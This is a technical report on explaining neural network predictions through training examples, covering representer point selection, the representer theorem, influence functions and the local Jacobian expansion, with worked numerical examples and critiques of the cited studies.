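# Explaining neural network predictions by training examples with surrogate models: representer points and related methods

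## Surrogate models, kernels and the question of which training examples matter

Training data attribution tries to trace a machine learning model's output back to the examples it learned from. For a given prediction, such as that a photograph shows a deer, an attribution method scores each training example's contribution. One family of methods computes these scores by replacing a neural network, or only its last layer, with a simpler model whose output is a sum over the training examples. Each example has its own term in the sum, which is positive if it raises the score for "deer" and negative if it lowers it. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a widely studied version in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) class such methods as post-hoc, meaning that people can apply them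 to a finished model that was not designed for them.

### A classifier in two parts

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and computes a score for each class. Most neural classifiers have two parts. The first, often many layers deep, turns the input into a list of p numbers, the last-layer features φ(x). The second is a single linear layer, a matrix W with one row of weights per class. The score for a class is the dot product w·φ(x), a weighted sum of the features, where w is the row for that class. These raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

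Training adjusts the parameters θ, which comprise W and everything inside the feature extractor, to lower a loss L(z, θ). The loss measures how badly the model does on an example z = (x, y) with correct label y. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and gradient descent takes repeated small steps against it. Many training procedures also penalise large weights. L2 regularisation adds the sum of the squared weights, times a strength λ, so that training on n examples minimises

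(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + λ‖W‖².

Practitioners mostly add the penalty to stop a model from fitting noise. For the methods in this report, the penalty also forces the fitted weights to take the form of a sum over training examples, as the theorem below shows.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to stand in for a network, so that its structure can be read as an explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which fits a linear surrogate around one input. LIME's terms are features of that input, such as words or image patches, whereas the surrogates discussed here have one term per training example. This choice determines which mistakes an explanation can expose. If a spam filter errs because somebody mislabelled a batch of old emails, a list of important training emails can include the mislabelled ones, while a list of important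 words can at best hint at the problem.

How well the explanation applies to the network depends on how closely the surrogate matches it. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the ideal surrogate as one that gives the same probabilities as the network on every input. Real surrogates fall short of that, and how close they come is called faithfulness. Engel and colleagues point out that equal test accuracy is weak evidence of faithfulness, since two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree about individual inputs.

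### Kernels and kernel machines

A sum over training examples requires a measure of how similar each example is to the input being explained. A kernel is a similarity measure that equals an inner product of feature vectors, K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, for some feature map φ. The dot product of a network's last-layer features is a kernel by construction. Another common kernel is the Gaussian, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions, but the formula gives the inner product without computing the feature vectors.

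*Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) describes a simple classifier that averages the feature vectors of each of two classes and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. Its score is the new input's average similarity to the positive examples minus its average similarity to the negative ones, plus a constant. Each of the n₊ positive examples therefore has weight 1/n₊ in the score, and each of the n₋ negative ones has weight −1/n₋.

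A kernel machine has the same shape with weights that may differ from example to example:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x).

The weight αᵢ of training example i is the same for every test input, but the example's contribution to a prediction, αᵢK(xᵢ, x), also depends on the test input x. Examples with positive contributions are excitatory for that prediction, and those with negative contributions are inhibitory. A large weight leads to a large contribution only if the example is also similar to the test input, as measured by the kernel.

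### The representer theorem

The class-average rule is a kernel machine by construction. Many ordinary fitting procedures also produce a kernel machine, even when they search over a much larger set of functions. *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) gives the standard statement of this result.

Start with a kernel K and consider all functions that are weighted sums, possibly infinite, of similarities K(·, u) to arbitrary points u, whether or not those points occur in the training data. This space (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space) has an inner product and hence a norm ‖f‖, and it has a convenient property: the value of f at x equals the inner product of f with the function K(·, x). Now choose f to minimise

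cost(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ); y₁, …, yₙ) + g(‖f‖),

where the cost may be any function of the training outputs and labels, and g is any strictly increasing function. The theorem states that every minimiser has the form f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), with the sum running over the n training examples and nothing else.

The short proof starts by writing any candidate f as s + v, where s is a weighted sum of the functions K(·, xᵢ), one for each training example xᵢ, and v is orthogonal to all of these functions.

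1. The output at a training example xⱼ is ⟨s + v, K(·, xⱼ)⟩ = ⟨s, K(·, xⱼ)⟩, because v is orthogonal to K(·, xⱼ). So v changes no training output, and the cost is the same with or without it.
2. Since s and v are orthogonal, ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖v‖². Unless v is zero, it makes the norm larger and so raises the penalty.

Dropping v leaves the cost alone and lowers the penalty, so a minimiser cannot contain any v.

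Kimeldorf and Wahba proved the result in 1971 for squared error with the penalty λ‖f‖². Schölkopf and colleagues extended it to arbitrary costs, including non-convex ones, and to increasing penalties. They also covered models with an unpenalised constant offset, which is added to the sum as a separate term. The theorem gives only the form of the solution. Finding the weights still requires optimisation, but over n numbers, whereas the original problem may have infinitely many dimensions. The argument depends on the penalty. If g is flat in places, some minimisers may have a nonzero v, although an equally good one without it always exists.

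A deep network as a whole is not generally the solution to a minimisation of this kind. Its last layer is much closer to one, because for fixed features φ(x) the logit is linear in φ(x), with the kernel φ(x)·φ(x′). Yeh and colleagues used this property in their representer theorem for neural networks.

### Two questions under one word

Researchers use "attribution" in two senses. In the first, attributions are terms that add up to the model's output. Engel and colleagues define each training example's attribution as a weighted similarity plus an equal share of any offset, so that the attributions sum exactly to the surrogate's logit. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, call this summing property efficiency, after a similar axiom in game theory. The second sense is counterfactual and refers to what would change if the model had been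 trained without the example. *CUPID* (2025), a work on choosing training data for robots, defines data attribution as an approximation of the change in performance after excluding one example.

A training example can have a large share in the sum even when removing it would not change the prediction. For example, suppose a model with one feature and output w·x is fitted by minimising the average squared error plus λw², with λ = 0.1, on two identical examples with x = 1 and target 1. The best weight is 1/(1 + λ), or about 0.91, so the output at x = 1 is also about 0.91, and each copy contributes half of it. Retraining without one of the copies gives the same weight, so the output does not change.

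Conversely, removing an example that contributes nothing to an output can still change that output. With two features and the same loss and penalty, let the training examples be a = (0, 1) and b = (1, 1), both with target 1, and consider the output at (1, 0). The dot product of a with this input is zero, so a contributes nothing. But the output is 0.12 when a is in the training set and 0.48 when it is not, because the fit relies mostly on the second feature when a is present and equally on both features when it is absent. These cases are deliberately extreme, but in general removing an example changes the weights of all the others. In a network, retraining usually changes the features φ(x) too, while a decomposition of the last layer holds them fixed.

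*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) surveys both kinds of method under the heading of influence. Of the seven leading methods it compares, representer points are one of two that do not estimate the effect of removing training examples.

### The leave-one-out effect and influence functions

The leave-one-out effect makes the counterfactual question precise. Write θ̂ for the parameters after training on all n examples and θ̂₋ᵢ for those after training without example i. For a test example z′, the effect on its loss is

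L(z′, θ̂₋ᵢ) − L(z′, θ̂),

which is positive when the example was helping. One can put a logit in place of the loss. Measuring the effect for every example takes n + 1 training runs, and even that is optimistic, because training a network involves chance. Two runs on identical data can give different predictions, and this noise can swamp the effect of one missing example. Averaging it away to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs for each example, by Hammoudeh and Lowd's account. Some researchers instead retrain on many random subsets and fit a regression to the outcomes.

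Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning. The influence of training example z on the loss at z′ is

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the training example's own loss. It gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters.
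- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how steeply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns the pull into a displacement, large in directions where the other examples put up little resistance and small where they put up a lot.
- ∇L(z′, θ̂) converts the displacement into a change in the test loss.
- The minus sign is there because parameters move against the gradient.

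The formula follows from giving z a small extra weight ε in the training objective. The gradient of the average loss R is zero at the old minimum θ̂, while the new minimum θ satisfies ∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0. Expanding this to first order around θ̂ gives a parameter change of about −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), and the chain rule then gives I(z, z′). Removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so the estimate of the leave-one-out effect is −I(z, z′)/n. Some later papers drop the minus sign from the formula, so interpreting the sign of a score requires checking the convention. For the two identical examples above, the influence is zero, which agrees with retraining. This is because Koh and Liang count the penalty as part of L, which makes each copy's gradient zero at the optimum.

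The Hessian distinguishes influence functions from a weighted similarity. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed influences with and without H⁻¹. Without it, every training image of the same digit as the test image looked helpful and every image of the other digit looked harmful, because pixel values are never negative. In fact, many images of the same digit were harmful. For a linear model, the formula without H⁻¹ reduces to a weight times a dot product, which is very close to a term in a kernel machine.

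The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a twice-differentiable and strictly convex loss. Koh and Liang found that estimated and actual leave-one-out effects matched closely on a ten-class logistic regression, which meets this assumption. The correlation was still 0.86 on a small convolutional network that had not converged, but they retrained it from the already trained parameters, which is a gentler test than starting from scratch. Larger networks are harder, and Hammoudeh and Lowd collect evidence that width, depth and the strength of regularisation can all degrade the estimates. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that neural networks usually violate the assumptions. They also note that the leave-one-out effect is itself a doubtful target, because it is sensitive to chance in training and tends to miss the joint effects of groups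 of examples.

### Why people want to know

The most direct use is finding bad data. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails in a spam training set of 4,147, then ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss. A simulated inspector who followed this ranking repaired the data with fewer checks than one who started with the highest losses or checked at random. Koh and Liang also studied a related worry, deliberate tampering, using an image classifier in which only the top layer was trained. Targeting each test image separately, they could flip 335 of 591 correct predictions by changing a single training image too slightly for a person to notice.

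Explanations by example can also trace a model's errors to the make-up of its training data. Koh and Liang studied a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will be readmitted to hospital, and removed 20 of the 24 children from its training set. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not clearly reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. But the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction for a misclassified child as the next most influential patients.

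Yeh and colleagues diagnosed why their network had labelled an antelope as a deer by decomposing the prediction into contributions from training examples, without considering the effect of removing any. The training images that counted most against "antelope" showed antelopes with other animals and were labelled as the other animal.

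## Representer point selection: splitting the last layer into training examples

The antelope diagnosis relies on a representer theorem for neural networks. Yeh and colleagues decompose only the last layer and treat everything below it as a fixed feature extractor. The classical theorem applies to minimisers, but people who train deep networks can rarely find a global minimum or prove that they have found one. Yeh and colleagues therefore require only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

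### Deriving the decomposition

Write zᵢ = Wφ(xᵢ) for the logits of training example i, one per class, and Lᵢ for the loss on that example. Training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ‖W‖²,

where the penalty applies to the last layer only. The derivation is short:

1. At a stationary point the gradient with respect to W is zero, so (1/n) Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂W + 2λW = 0.
2. W affects the loss on example i only through the logits zᵢ, so by the chain rule ∂Lᵢ/∂W = (∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.
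3. Solving for W gives W = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀ, with αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) ∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ.
4. Multiplying by the features of a test input x gives its logits: Wφ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x).

The result is a kernel machine whose kernel is the dot product of last-layer features. Each αᵢ has one entry per class, so every class has its own decomposition, with the same similarities but different weights. Yeh and colleagues use the name "representer points" for the training examples with the largest positive or negative contributions. (Some papers write the penalty as (λ/2)‖W‖², which turns the factor 1/(2λn) into 1/(λn).)

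The penalty pulls W towards zero, while each training example pulls it in the direction that would lower that example's loss. At the stationary point these pulls cancel, so W is proportional to the sum of the examples' pulls, and αᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ is example i's contribution to W. Yeh and colleagues therefore describe αᵢ as the example's resistance to shrinking the weight matrix.

For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to a class's logit is the probability p that the network assigns to that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. A training image of a deer therefore has a positive weight, (1 − p)/(2λn), in the "deer" logit and a negative weight, −p/(2λn), in the logit of any other class, where p is now the probability of that other class. An image that the network classifies correctly with near certainty has almost no weight, and sorting images by the weight for their own class is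 the same as sorting them by loss. In many networks the last-layer features are never negative because they are outputs of a ReLU, the function max(z, 0). The label alone then determines the sign of a contribution, as with the pixels in Koh and Liang's digit test, so only training images of deer can raise the "deer" logit and only images of other classes can lower it.

The squared norm is convenient because its gradient is a multiple of W, so step 3 takes only a division. The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights and drives many of them to exactly zero, but its gradient contains only their signs. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-Dimensional Models*, Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023) recover the weights by multiplying each sign by the size of the fitted weight. For a linear model with weights w, this again gives a sum over training examples, but the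 similarity becomes Σⱼ |wⱼ| φⱼ(xᵢ) φⱼ(x), so features with zero weight drop out. Tsai, Yu and colleagues derive a similar sum for the nuclear norm, a penalty that favours low-rank matrices, and use it to explain the suggestions of recommender systems.

### How exact the stationary point has to be

The theorem holds for any depth and architecture below the last layer, and those lower layers need no penalty. The loss need not be convex. However, the objective must include an L2 penalty on W with λ > 0, and the gradient of the objective with respect to W must be zero.

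Suppose training stops early and leaves a gradient G with respect to W. Step 3 then gives W = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ + G/(2λ), so the sum over training examples differs from the network's logits by Gφ(x)/(2λ). With λ = 0.001, the factor 1/(2λ) is 500, so a leftover gradient too small to matter for accuracy can still cause a large error in the decomposition.

Ordinary training seldom converges precisely enough. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) note that practitioners rarely, if ever, train modern networks to even moderately precise convergence. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from small random batches, so the parameters keep moving around a solution. Yeh and colleagues let it converge as far as it will, then switch to a more precise solver. They suggest either gradient descent with a line search, which tries out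 step sizes at each step, or L-BFGS, which approximates second derivatives from recent gradients. Only W needs this extra training, so it takes fairly little computation.

Pruthi and colleagues, who propose a rival method, criticize the extra solver for being complex and using a lot of memory. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect skipping it to produce poor estimates. They also point out that using it makes methods harder to compare, because fine-tuning changes the network's parameters and another method may be explaining the original ones.

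Many last layers also add a constant, the bias, to each logit. If the penalty does not cover the bias, it remains a separate term outside the sum. *PARIS* (Camporeale, 2025) uses the theorem to prune the training data of a network that forecasts magnetic storms. It instead treats the bias as part of the features, which in effect adds a feature that always equals 1 and so raises every similarity by 1.

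### Training with the penalty

Yeh and colleagues apply the theorem in two ways. The simpler one is to include the penalty when training the network, so that the sum decomposes the logits of the network actually in use. They argue that this has no drawback, since the penalty is common practice anyway. A conference reviewer of their paper was less sure and suggested that they report the accuracy of networks trained this way. Because the method places a condition on how the network is trained, Madsen and colleagues remark that one could also class it as intrinsic, meaning that the interpretability comes from the design of the model.

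A small regression problem shows the whole calculation. It has three training examples with two features each, and the last layer has a single output w·φ(x). The loss on each example is half the squared error, and λ = 1/6, so 2λn = 1. Setting the gradient to zero gives 3w₁ + w₂ = 4 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 0, so w = (1.5, −0.5). The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is the output minus the label, so each weight αᵢ is the label minus the output, which is the part of the label that the model did not fit. The last two columns of the table refer to a test input with features (2, 1).

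| Features | Label | Output | Weight αᵢ | Similarity to (2, 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The contributions sum to 2.5, which matches the last layer's direct output of 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1. The second example has the largest absolute weight, but the third contributes twice as much because it is three times as similar to the test input. For a test input with features (1, 3), the weights stay the same and the similarities become 1, 3 and 4. The contributions are then 0.5, −4.5 and 4, and the output is 0. An output near zero can therefore result from large contributions that cancel.

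With squared loss, one can also compute the weights without finding w first, using α = (K + 2λn I)⁻¹y, where K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of labels. Camporeale adapts this formula to networks whose last layer does not exactly solve the penalised problem. Rather than being chosen first, λ is estimated as the value that best fits the penalised problem to the last layer that training produced. In the notation used here, the estimate of 2λn is the sum over training examples of output × (label − output), divided by ‖w‖². In the small problem above this gives (0.75 + 0.75 + 1)/2.5 = 1, the correct value. For a real network some mismatch remains, because a single number cannot in general satisfy one equation per feature. Camporeale assumes that the mismatch is small enough to be harmless and relies on the forecasting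 results to support this.

### Explaining a finished network

Often the network already exists, and whoever trained it may not have used the penalty. Retraining it with one could lead to a different stationary point and different behaviour, and explanations of the new network would not apply to the old one. For this case Yeh and colleagues keep the features and fit a new last layer that imitates the network's outputs. If z°ᵢ are the original network's logits on training example i, the new W minimises

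(1/n) Σᵢ L(z°ᵢ, Wφ(xᵢ)) + λ‖W‖².

The new layer is a surrogate for the old one, trained to match the original network's outputs instead of the labels. Because the features are fixed and the loss is convex, the problem has a single minimum, and the solver can start from the original last layer. The theorem still applies to the trained surrogate, but the sum now equals the surrogate's logits, so it matches the original network only as well as the surrogate does.

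Yeh and colleagues require a convex loss that is "suitable" to the activation function σ, meaning that every minimiser of the loss gives the same output after σ as the original network. They compare outputs after σ because different logits can give the same final output. For instance, adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

For softmax, they use the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities. If q is the list of the original network's probabilities for an example and p the surrogate's, the gradient of this loss with respect to the surrogate's logits is p − q, which is zero only when the two agree. For a ReLU unit with logit z, where the original network has z°, they use

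½ max(z, 0)·z − max(z°, 0)·z.

Its gradient is max(z, 0) − max(z°, 0), again the difference between the two outputs after activation. If the original unit is off, any negative z is equally good. The ReLU version can decompose hidden units as well as final logits by treating the part of the network below a hidden layer as a separate network.

With the softmax loss, the formula for the weights becomes

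αᵢ = (q(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ)) / (2λn).

An example's weight for a class is proportional to the original network's probability for that class minus the surrogate's. This is an odd basis for an explanation because it measures the surrogate's error, and if the surrogate imitated the network perfectly, the numerator of every weight would be zero.

The weights nevertheless do not vanish as λ shrinks. Suppose a two-class problem has a single logit and a single training example whose only feature is 1. If the network's logit is 2, the sigmoid function converts it into a probability of 0.881. With λ = 0.01, the surrogate's logit is 1.71, and its probability differs from the network's by 0.034. With λ = 0.001, the logit is 1.96 and the gap is only 0.0039. But the formula divides the gap by 2λ, which is now ten times smaller, so the weight rises from 1.71 to 1.96, and it approaches 2 as λ shrinks further. With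 many examples, the weighted features must still add up to the surrogate's last layer, which approaches one that gives the original probabilities on the training data, so the weights cannot all go to zero.

λ does change how the weights are spread over the examples. A very large λ pushes the surrogate's logits towards zero and its probabilities towards uniform. With ten classes, every training image that the original network classifies with near certainty then has a weight of about 0.9/(2λn) for its own class, so only similarity distinguishes these images. When λ is very small and there are many more examples than features, the weight tends to concentrate on images about which the original network is unsure. For an image that the network classifies with near certainty, even a noticeable difference between its logits and the surrogate's hardly changes the probability, so the gap between their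 probabilities in the numerator is tiny.

The choice of λ therefore affects the explanation. Yeh and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a small λ lets the surrogate come arbitrarily close to the original network but can make fitting slow. A small λ also magnifies any gradient that remains when the solver stops. *Representer Point Selection*, DEEL's documentation for a software version of the method, instead says that the surrogate needs strong regularisation. The software has default values for the number of passes over the data and for the line search, but the user must supply λ. *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) reports that different values of λ can bring different training images to the top. It also reports near-identical lists for all test images that the network assigns to the same class.

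### Does the sum match the network?

Yeh and colleagues tested the second procedure on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They fitted the surrogate with λ = 0.001, computed the sum over training examples for every training and test image, applied softmax, and compared the results with the actual probabilities. The correlation was almost 1 on both training and test images, and the whole procedure took less than a minute.

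This is a good result, but most of the points lay at the two ends of the line, where both probabilities are close to 0 or both are close to 1. A correlation over such points is high whenever the two models agree on confident classifications, so it reveals little about images the network classifies with less confidence. It is also not entirely clear which outputs were compared. The sum can differ from the original network's output because the surrogate imitates the network badly, or because the solver stops before reaching the surrogate's stationary point. Yeh and colleagues' notation for the "actual" output lacks the label they use elsewhere for the original parameters, so it may refer to the refitted network, in which case the correlation tests only the solver.

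### Speed and vanishing influence values

After the surrogate is fitted, explaining a prediction takes one pass through the network and n dot products with stored features. Yeh and colleagues compared the speed of this method with that of influence functions on 50 random test images. On CIFAR-10, fitting the surrogate took 7.09 seconds, and explaining each test image took 0.10 seconds. Influence functions needed no fitting but took an average of 267 seconds per test image, with a standard deviation nearly as large. Explaining all 50 images would therefore take about 12 seconds with the surrogate, including fitting, and more than three and a half hours with influence functions. On Animals with Attributes, a dataset of animal photographs, fitting took 12.41 seconds and each image took 0.19 seconds, compared with 173 seconds per image for influence functions.

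The speed of representer points impressed one conference reviewer more than anything else in the paper. However, Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a later algorithm makes influence functions 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. If that speedup held for the CIFAR-10 comparison, influence functions would take about 0.03 to 0.3 seconds per image, similar to representer points.

The 2018 comparison also exposed numerical problems with influence functions. Out of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, more than 300 had an influence value of exactly zero for every training image, so influence functions could not be used to identify helpful or harmful examples for them. Roughly another 200 had maximum values between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸, small enough to cause trouble in further computation. Representer values did not have these problems on any of the test images.

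Influence scores can be zero because the influence formula contains the gradient of the test loss, which can round to zero when the network is correct and almost certain. Representer points decompose the logit, which is usually large in those cases. Computing influence on the logit would remove this source of zeros, but it would not help if the gradients of the training examples had also vanished, as they can when a network trained without a penalty separates the classes by a wide margin. The L2 penalty rules this out for representer points, because a nonzero last layer requires some nonzero weights on the training examples.

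Yeh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network that separates two well-spaced groups of points in the plane. For the test point they show, every influence value is zero, while the largest representer values belong to training points near the boundary between the groups. However, Pruthi and colleagues note that representer points can explain only the prediction, not the loss, so they do not directly show which training examples made the model more or less wrong.

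### Reading the examples, and splitting sensitivity maps

To illustrate explanations for images, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, to over 90% test accuracy on Animals with Attributes, then fitted a surrogate last layer. For a photograph of a rhino, the inhibitory examples included similar-looking elephants and zebras. They interpreted such images as showing why the network might be less likely to predict "rhino". They also tried the method on a recurrent network that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. For one unfavourable review, the top excitatory and top inhibitory examples both contained negative language, but the inhibitory example was a favourable review whose negative words were about a character in the film.

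These interpretations come from a person looking at a handful of examples. Two reviewers called the evidence for the quality of the explanations subjective. One of them could not see how the training images explained the prediction and wanted a heat map over each inhibitory image to show which part counted against the class.

The paper does contain heat maps, although of a different kind. A sensitivity map shows how strongly a logit reacts to a small change in each pixel of the test image, and its values are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. The logit is a sum over training examples in which only φ(x) depends on the test image, so the map splits in the same way:

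∂(logit)/∂x = Σᵢ αᵢ ∂(φ(xᵢ)·φ(x))/∂x,

where αᵢ is the weight for the class in question. Each term is a map over the test image. It shows which pixels would make the test image more or less similar to training image i, scaled by that image's weight.

Yeh and colleagues show the split for a zebra and a moose, using SmoothGrad, which reduces the noise in such maps. The overall map for the zebra concentrates on its face. Among the maps for the four most influential training images, the one that focuses most on the head comes from the training image with the clearest view of a zebra's face, while the others put more weight on the background. For the moose, three of the four training images show the animal's body distinctly, and their maps highlight the moose in the test image more than the fourth map does. The split is exact for the surrogate, but two photographs are too few to establish a general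 pattern in what the maps highlight. The maps also don't meet the reviewer's request, because they mark regions of the test image and don't show which part of a training image made it influential. The dot product treats both images alike, so one could get the kind of map the reviewer wanted by holding αᵢ fixed and differentiating with respect to the training image's pixels instead.

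## Two revisions of the last-layer surrogate: local Jacobian expansion and support vector machines

Sui and colleagues showed how much representer points can depend on λ by explaining a ResNet's classification of one CIFAR-10 test image with λ set to 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. None of the top three training images at 10⁻⁵ were in the top three at any other setting, and no image appeared in more than two of the four lists. Each list comes from a surrogate with different regularisation, so it is hard to say which list, if any, explains the original network.

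The lists also varied too little from one test image to the next. With λ fixed, four test images that the network assigned to the same class had the same top three training images, in the same order. Similarly, two favourable film reviews had identical top threes under a recurrent network. Someone investigating why the network misclassified an image would learn only which training images are prominent in the class it predicted.

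Sui and colleagues responded with a different decomposition of the same last layer. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024; preprint revised July 2025) kept a surrogate but used a support vector machine, mainly to make explanations shorter and faster to compute.

### Why test images of one class share a list

The contribution of training example i to a logit is αᵢφ(xᵢ)·φ(x). Sui and colleagues treat αᵢφ(xᵢ) as a single term. Up to a constant, it is the gradient of example i's loss with respect to the last layer, and it is the same for every test input. They argue that this gradient dominates the product, so small differences in φ(x) between test images of one class hardly affect the ranking of the training images. On a network that separates horses from cars, they found that the ranking closely followed this term.

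Cross-entropy makes such dominance likely. Suppose the penalty was part of training, and the network is nearly certain about two training images of deer. The "deer" logit exceeds the next-highest logit by 6 for one image and by 8 for the other, and all other classes have negligible probability. The probabilities of the wrong class are then about 0.0025 and 0.0003, which gives the first image more than seven times the weight of the second. If their similarities to a test image differ by only 10%, the first image will rank higher even if it is the less similar one.

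Neural collapse probably makes the problem worse, although Sui and colleagues do not discuss it. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets and kept training them long after they had stopped making mistakes on the training data. In this late phase, the last-layer features of training images from the same class converged towards their average.

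If the collapse were complete, every training image of a deer would have the same features μ, and its contribution to the "deer" logit would be αᵢμ·φ(x). Only the weights αᵢ would differ between these images, so the weights alone would determine their ranking. This would hold for any test image with a positive μ·φ(x), even one with unusual features, because only the training features need to collapse. This matters because *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet's features collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images.

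Last-layer features in real networks do not collapse completely. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) found that they still depend on the structure of the inputs, so some differences within a class remain. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions under which to expect collapse, including clean labels, training well past zero error, and at most one more class than there are features. If the reasoning above is right, representer points should be most repetitive for networks that meet these conditions. One could test this by comparing lists of representer points from earlier and later in the same training run.

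### Expanding around a nearby layer

Sui and colleagues' local Jacobian expansion needs no penalty. Let W be the trained last layer's weights, written as a single vector, and let gᵢ(W) be the gradient of example i's loss with respect to W.

1. If training has nearly converged, the gradients almost cancel, so (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(W) ≈ 0.
2. One small step of gradient ascent leads from W to a nearby layer W* with a slightly higher loss.
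3. A first-order expansion around W* approximates the average gradient at W, which gives 0 ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(W*) + H(W − W*), where H is the Hessian of the average loss at W*.
4. Solving for the original layer gives W ≈ W* − (1/n) Σᵢ H⁻¹gᵢ(W*).

Sharing W* equally among the n examples turns this into a sum with one term per example. The contribution of example i to the logits is

(1/n) [W* − H⁻¹gᵢ(W*)] φ(x).

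At an exact minimum, the full gradient is zero, so gradient ascent would not change the parameters. Sui and colleagues use stochastic gradient ascent, which can still change them because the gradient of a random batch is rarely zero.

The sum approximates the network's own logits, so there is no need to fit a surrogate or choose λ. The method also works for XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, which Sui and colleagues could not combine with the refitting that representer points require. They repeated their two demonstrations with the new method. The test image whose explanation had changed with λ kept the same top three training images for step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.01, but this range is only twentyfold, whereas λ had varied ten-thousandfold. The four test images that had shared a list now had 11 different training images in the 12 places of their top-three lists.

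However, the sum is less informative than it appears, because it divides almost the whole prediction evenly among all the training examples, relevant or not. Each example receives W*φ(x)/n, an equal share of the displaced layer's output. Sui and colleagues mention that this share depends only on the test input. Their formula also implies that the remaining terms, which alone distinguish between examples, add up to Wφ(x) − W*φ(x), the small difference between the two layers' outputs. These terms can be large individually, but they nearly cancel.

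A regression with one feature shows the effect. The output is w·x, the loss is half the squared error, and the best fit to the three examples in the table is w = 2. Suppose the ascent step moves w to 2.1. The table's last three columns are for a test input with feature 1.

| Feature | Label | Output | Equal share | Own term | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.70 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
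| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.97 |

The contributions sum to 2, as they should, but the examples' own terms sum to −0.1. The second example gets about a third of the output, although the model fits it perfectly. The first has a positive contribution even though removing it would raise the output from 2 to 2.4. Adding the equal share to every example doesn't affect their ranking, but it can change the signs of their contributions, so it would be safer to call an example excitatory or inhibitory according to its own term.

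Sui and colleagues also write the result as a kernel machine, with a weight αᵢ times the similarity φ(xᵢ)·φ(x). But the equal share contains no φ(xᵢ), so their formula for the weight divides W* by the feature vector φ(xᵢ), and division by a vector has no standard meaning. One could divide the equal share by the number φ(xᵢ)·φ(x) instead, but then the weight would change with the test input, whereas a kernel machine's weights are fixed. This problem does not affect the contributions, since one can compute them without a separate weight.

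### How close this comes to influence functions

The term specific to each example is close to an influence-function estimate. As the ascent step shrinks to zero, W* approaches W, and the term becomes −H⁻¹gᵢ(W)φ(x)/n, which estimates how much the logit would fall without example i. Each contribution is then an equal share of the logit plus this estimated leave-one-out effect. This would also explain why the step size made so little difference.

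Sui and colleagues name two differences between influence functions and the local Jacobian expansion. Influence functions multiply by the gradient of the test loss, while the expansion adds the equal share. Influence functions also take derivatives at W, while the expansion takes them at W*. Because the expansion doesn't multiply by that gradient, it avoids one source of the zero influence values that Yeh and colleagues found.

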